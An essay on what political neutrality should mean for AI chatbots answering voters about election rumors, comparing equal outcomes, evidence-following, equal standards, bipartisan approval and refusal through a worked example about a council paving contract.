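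Patten considers neutrality of aim too lenient. A government might make the majority's religion official only to strengthen its own authority, not to promote the religion, yet few people would call the policy neutral. The 2025 federal order on AI purchases has the same weakness, because it applies to partisan judgments that developers encode "intentionally". A developer could build a search tool that reaches only newspapers that support A without intending to help A.

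Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem. Almost no policy would count as neutral, because even basic freedoms make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality usually mention this version only to set it aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall argued in 2001 that they do so too quickly.

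To illustrate neutrality of treatment, Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any team that signs up. Softball players gain much more than cricket players, because hardly anyone in town wants to play cricket, but the rule is the same for both.

Patten is writing about governments and ways of life, where no record shows who is right, but the reasoning also helps with rumors. Patten argues that neutrality matters because it serves people's fair chance to live by their own ideals, and that it can give way to other important values. Neutrality between candidates similarly serves voters' freedom to choose, and correcting a claim about A's vote does not threaten that freedom.

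### The case for equal outcomes

The argument for equal outcomes has three premises:

1. A chatbot that talks to millions of voters should not favor either candidate.
2. The way to tell whether it favors a candidate is to look at its effects, since outsiders cannot check the developer's aims.
3. Corrections, confirmations and tone all affect how candidates do.

A chatbot that rejects all unfounded rumors is not biased in favor of candidate A merely because more of them are about A. This fits the definition of bias used by Phan and colleagues, who write that someone who dislikes all animals equally is not biased against cats. Their definition supports applying the same standards to both candidates more than it supports requiring the same results for both. In practice, they come closest to requiring the same results, because their training rewards a tone midway between left and right, but they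 exempt points of consensus.

The premise about effects is the weakest, because an effect has to be measured against a baseline. A voter who reads the correction thinks much better of A than a voter who believes the paving rumor, but only about as well of A as a voter who never heard it. If the right baseline is a campaign without false rumors, the neutral policy is to correct all of them, even if that means ninety corrections for A and ten for B. Neutrality of effect would then support following the evidence. Requiring equal numbers of corrections would lead to errors whenever the candidates face different numbers of false rumors.

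### Following the evidence alone

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, gives the boldest defense of following the evidence. The part that concerns facts runs as follows:

1. Developers should train models to be honest.
2. An honest model reports what the best evidence or expert consensus supports.
3. Some false claims are more common on one side of politics. Hagendorff's examples are the denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness, both more common on the far right.
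4. An honest model will therefore contradict one side more often, which is no reason to change it.

Hagendorff accepts that a model would look more neutral if it gave false accounts equal weight, but it would be less honest.

This is a good argument for correcting the rumor about A. But Hagendorff also claims that honest, harmless models must lean left, and much of that claim depends on harmlessness. Developers' rules emphasize fairness and avoiding harm, which Hagendorff associates with liberals, and leave out authority, loyalty and tradition. This emphasis may help explain why models lean left on questions of value, but it is irrelevant to whether A voted.

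On questions of fact, which side a model leans toward depends on which falsehoods are circulating. If most of the false rumors in a race attack a conservative, an honest model's corrections will mostly help the conservative. Hagendorff also cites the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, but facts probably explain little of the lean they found.

Hagendorff criticizes researchers for treating a left lean as a problem. Following this view is risky because a developer who assumed that every lean came from honesty would have no reason to look for leans that come from mistakes.

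An accurate answer can also be slanted. As the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* puts it, "there are plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts". A chatbot could mention the contract that A's brother won and leave out a similar contract that went to someone in B's family.

### Equal standards with unequal results

This position keeps the commitment to evidence and adds a check for favoritism. Its premises are that voters need true answers and that a model's errors or selective details can help one candidate. The model should therefore apply the same standards to every candidate when it judges rumors and chooses which details to include, and accept that the number of rumors it judges true or false may differ between candidates.

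Peters and colleagues hold a version of this view about party positions. They check both calibration and equal treatment, because a model can do well on average and still serve some parties badly.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) turns a similar idea into editorial rules, developed through interviews with senior experts. It sets a separate neutrality standard for each kind of prompt, including purely factual questions, prompts with false premises, and questions about what people should do. Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and with tests that substitute or remove words. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines.

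One objection is that "equal" could mean several things. Patten illustrates this with a philanthropist who has two projects to fund and can either give both the same amount or divide the money so that they do about equally well.

If a chatbot runs three searches on every rumor, it will find much more about a candidate whom reporters follow closely than about one they ignore. Searching longer when a rumor concerns the ignored candidate gives both candidates' rumors a more equal chance of an accurate verdict. That seems a better meaning of equal standards than an equal number of searches, because voters need accurate verdicts.

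### Answers both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval because they think widely used AI models, like mediators in a conflict, need the trust of both sides. In their view, a country is better off when its citizens share one trusted source than when each faction trusts a different one.

They tested this only on questions of value, but they suspect that most disputes about facts are disputes about sources and how to interpret them. For example, B's supporters might distrust the council's minutes because the clerk is a friend of A's. That is a fair concern, and a chatbot can respond by pointing to the separate recording without changing its verdict.

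Deciding who counts as a side is harder. One method that Stray and colleagues suggest guarantees a place to any like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer has room for three views, the group needs a third of the population. A view qualifies by how many people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is. If a campaign convinced a third of the public that A voted for the contract, that false claim would be guaranteed a place in the answer.

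Users' approval is more useful for choosing among answers that are already accurate. A developer could discard every answer that misstates the evidence or exaggerates the doubt, then choose the remaining answer that both sides like best. B's supporters would probably accept "The minutes show that A left before the vote" more readily than "That is a smear", though both answers reject the rumor. Andrew Hall and coauthors found that users considered neutrally worded answers less biased and of higher quality, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall acknowledges that users' perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant.

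### Declining to answer

A chatbot that refuses to discuss either candidate cannot be wrong about a rumor and seems to favor neither. Google's limits on election questions in 2024 followed similar reasoning. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but poor on usefulness and user control.

The fairness rating for refusal is too generous when the question is about a rumor. A refusal leaves a candidate under suspicion if the rumor is false and protects the candidate if it is true. It also sends voters back to wherever they heard the rumor.

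Refusing only suspicious questions does not solve this. Fisher and colleagues prefer that a model refuse deceptively worded questions about conspiracy theories, such as one asking how much longer "they" can keep the secret. But a voter who sincerely believes the rumor may ask, "Why did A vote for the brother's firm?", and a refusal would leave that voter misinformed.

A chatbot that cannot search the web should decline to judge a rumor newer than its training data and should tell the voter where to find the council's minutes.

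### Could symmetry be safer in practice?

Someone who prefers equal standards in principle might still want equal outcomes in practice, because models make mistakes. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that ChatGPT was disproportionately likely to reject statements about the far-right AfD, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 political headlines. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it labeled three correctly, called four false, and was unsure about 13. That model is several generations old, but errors of this kind would help whichever candidate was the subject of more damaging true stories.

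Forcing equal outcomes would not repair such errors. Suppose a model calls 60% of the rumors about A false and 40% of those about B. If the developer has good reason to believe the true shares are equal, moving both figures to 50% might help. Otherwise, the developer is replacing the model's judgment with a guess. The evidence-matched swap test can help show how large the bias is and which candidate it favors, so the developer can correct the model itself.

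Skewed sources are harder to detect, because a model can report them faithfully and still be wrong. Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in the training data of several open models. They ask developers to disclose what the data contain, but do not recommend balancing opinions equally, pointing out that giving every opinion the same opportunity could extend to apologies for Nazism. For a rumor about a vote, the model can avoid much of the problem by consulting the minutes instead of commentary. When no such record exists, it should sound less certain, whichever candidate is involved.

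The number of users also matters. Suppose a million voters ask about a rumor. If they rely on 20 newsrooms of equal size, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an average of 50,000 voters will get the wrong answer, and there is almost no chance that most of them will. If they all rely on one chatbot that has the same 5% chance of error and gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that all million will get the wrong answer.

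This is a good reason to require strong evidence before a popular chatbot flatly calls a rumor true or false, and to fix mistakes quickly. But it doesn't justify calling every rumor disputed, because if the rumor has been refuted, all million voters are certain to get a misleading answer.

The remaining worry is that corrections from a model that seems partisan will persuade nobody. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspicion made a chatbot's corrections less effective, but most of the effect remained. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites research on ordinary fact-checking in which corrections worked across party lines, seldom backfired, and influenced even people who distrusted fact-checkers. Its own experiments tested whether this extends to chatbots with a political leaning. Lost trust is a real problem, but a developer can reduce it by wording corrections carefully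 and showing the evidence, without changing the verdict.

### What if inventing rumors pays?

Enforcing symmetry also gives campaigns more reason to make up rumors. If a chatbot calls every rumor disputed, a made-up story gets the same verdict as a true one, and making up a story takes less work than proving one.

Take a rumor about A with a 2% chance of being true, so that only one in 50 such rumors is true on average. Suppose 10,000 voters who lean toward A ask a chatbot about it. Each voter's chance of abandoning A is a fifth of the probability that they give the rumor. Inventing and spreading a rumor costs B's campaign the equivalent of 100 votes in effort and risk, while investigating and proving a true story costs 500. If "disputed" leaves voters thinking that a rumor has a 40% chance of being true, the results are:

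| Story and answer | Probability voters give it | Votes A loses | Net gain for B's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, "disputed" | 40% | 800 | 700 |
| Invented, "very unlikely" | 2% | 40 | −60 |
| Proven, "disputed" | 40% | 800 | 300 |
| Proven, "confirmed" | 98% | 1,960 | 1,460 |

If the chatbot calls every story disputed, B's campaign gains more than twice as much from an invented story as from a proven one. If the chatbot follows the evidence, the campaign loses votes by inventing a story and gains many by proving one. Under these assumptions, spreading an invented rumor helps the campaign whenever voters who have read the chatbot's answer still think the rumor has more than a 5% chance of being true.

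The chatbot could do slightly more to deter campaigns from inventing rumors by declaring false every rumor with a 2% chance of being true, but it would then deny a true story one time in 50. Answering "There is no good evidence for this, and it is very unlikely" would deter them nearly as much without that error. But the estimate has to be sound, because if the real chance were 30%, the same answer would protect candidate A from a reasonable suspicion.

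If the chatbot may correct only as many rumors about candidate A as about candidate B, B's supporters can spread a few absurd stories about A first. Once the chatbot has reached its limit correcting those, their later rumors will go uncorrected.

Defenders of symmetry might point out that both campaigns can invent rumors. The effects cancel only if they do so equally often and equally well, and voters end up less informed either way. Defenders might also argue that voters will learn to ignore the word "disputed". Campaigns would then gain nothing by inventing stories, but they would also gain nothing by proving true ones.

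There is some evidence that the prospect of clear verdicts deters false claims. For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in the months before the November 2012 election. The letters described the risks to their reputation and electoral security if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. They were substantially less likely than other legislators to receive a negative fact-checking rating or to have their accuracy questioned publicly. Someone who posts anonymously has no such reputation to lose, so a chatbot can deter them only by reducing what they gain from the rumor.

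### What if someone manufactures the evidence?

A chatbot that follows evidence gives campaigns a reason to fake evidence, and the easiest way is to repeat a rumor. Suppose the chatbot initially gives the rumor a 2% chance of being true and treats every repost as separate evidence that raises the odds by a tenth. Forty reposts would multiply the odds by 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and raise the probability to 48%. If all forty copy one anonymous post, the chatbot should count them as one piece of evidence, which would raise the probability to only about 2.2%.

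Most training text consists of people asserting things. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a model that would treat "someone said x" and "x is true" as different statements and estimate a probability for x itself. The paper assumes, pending validation, that this will work in areas where the training data include no directly established facts.

Forged documents are a more serious threat. Suppose a letter appears that seems to prove the rumor, and that such a letter had a 50% chance of surfacing if the rumor is true and a 5% chance of being forged if it is false. The letter is then ten times as likely to appear if the rumor is true, so it raises the rumor's probability from 2% to 17%. If easier forgery raises the 5% to 25%, the same letter raises the rumor's probability only to 4%.

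A model that reasons this way gives documents less weight as they become easier to fake, which limits what forgers can gain. This also hurts honest witnesses, because their real documents lose weight too. They need ways to show where a document came from, such as having a clerk compare it with the council's files. Calling everything disputed would not protect against manipulation, since a campaign that wanted that verdict could get it without forging anything.

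### A refuted rumor and a confirmed one

In the original paving case, the minutes and the recording show that A did not vote, while in a second version they show that A did. The table applies the five positions to both versions and to a third rumor that nobody has confirmed or disproved.

| Position | Refuted | Confirmed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Correct it if B's total allows | Confirm it if B's total allows | Match the verdict on a rumor about B |
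| Evidence alone | A did not vote | A voted | Report what the evidence supports |
| Equal standards | A did not vote, as for B | A voted, as for B | Report the evidence and how hard anyone has looked |
| Approval of both sides | Probably "disputed" | Probably "disputed" | Give both campaigns' accounts |
| Declining | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

A chatbot reaches the same verdict on the refuted rumor whether it follows the evidence alone or applies equal standards. The rest of its answer can differ, because only equal standards require it to mention B's brother in a matching case.

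The confirmed rumor is a better test of whether a model protects A. A chatbot that has corrected many false stories about A should confirm this one just as plainly, and can add A's explanation if there is one. A rule requiring equal outcomes for both candidates would make the chatbot wait for a confirmed story about B or go looking for one. If it waited, voters would miss a true story only because B had done nothing comparable.

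### An unresolved rumor three days before the vote

On the Saturday before a Tuesday election, an anonymous account posts a photograph of a letter in which Candidate A seems to promise the brother's firm next year's paving contract. A's campaign calls the letter a forgery, and the council's office is closed until Monday.

A rumor's timing can be some reason to doubt it. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models people who choose when to release information before a deadline. Releasing it early exposes it to more scrutiny but makes it more credible. In the model, those with something to hide release their information later, and the paper finds support for this in data on U.S. presidential scandals. *Vital Signs* (Holden, 2020) gives the example of October 1980 claims that President Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence, which the three researchers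 count as a fake scandal.

A chatbot should give a rumor's timing only limited weight. True stories can emerge late too, and if chatbots treated every late story as false, a candidate with a real secret would be safe from exposure in the last week of the campaign. The lack of confirmation also means little after only a day.

Under equal standards, a good answer on Sunday evening might be:

> Nobody has confirmed this letter or shown that it is fake. An anonymous account posted a photograph of it on Saturday, and A's campaign says it is a forgery. The council could compare it with its files, but its office is closed until Monday. The brother's firm did win this year's contract, though the minutes show that A left the room before that vote. A photograph from an unnamed source is weak evidence, especially this close to an election, when there is little time to check it. The claim would be much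 stronger if the council or a named witness confirmed it. The council posts its statements on its website.

The answer gives no percentage, because nobody has the data to choose between, say, 4% and 17%. It includes a fact that may embarrass A and does not bring up B. If the letter were about B and the evidence were the same, only the names should change. The chatbot should also give the date, since the answer could be wrong by Monday afternoon.

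If the letter proves genuine, this answer will have helped A just before the vote. But treating the letter as credible would help B if the letter proved fake, which is more likely as of Sunday evening.

### When a user asks why the chatbot corrects only claims about A

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about three rumors, all about candidate A, and the chatbot rejects each one. The voter then asks why it corrects only claims about A. The voter may have asked about nobody else, more of the false rumors may be about A, or the chatbot may be biased. The chatbot usually has no access to its conversations with other people, so it cannot determine from one conversation which explanation is right.

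A good reply would point out that all three questions were about A and show the evidence for each verdict. It would also acknowledge that the model could have a bias that doesn't show in a single conversation, and offer to check any rumor about B in the same way. The voter could test for bias by inventing a case and asking about it twice, once with each candidate's name.

The voter has complained but offered no new evidence about A, so the chatbot should not soften its earlier verdicts or volunteer an unchecked rumor about B. If the voter does offer new evidence, the chatbot should reconsider.

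Only the company can answer the question for the whole campaign. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a model's leanings and their possible sources, such as its training data and developers. A version for rumors could list how many stories users asked about for each candidate, the chatbot's verdicts, and how many of them an independent panel found wrong. If the panel found that the chatbot wrongly cleared A more often than B when the evidence was similar, the voter's suspicion would be justified.
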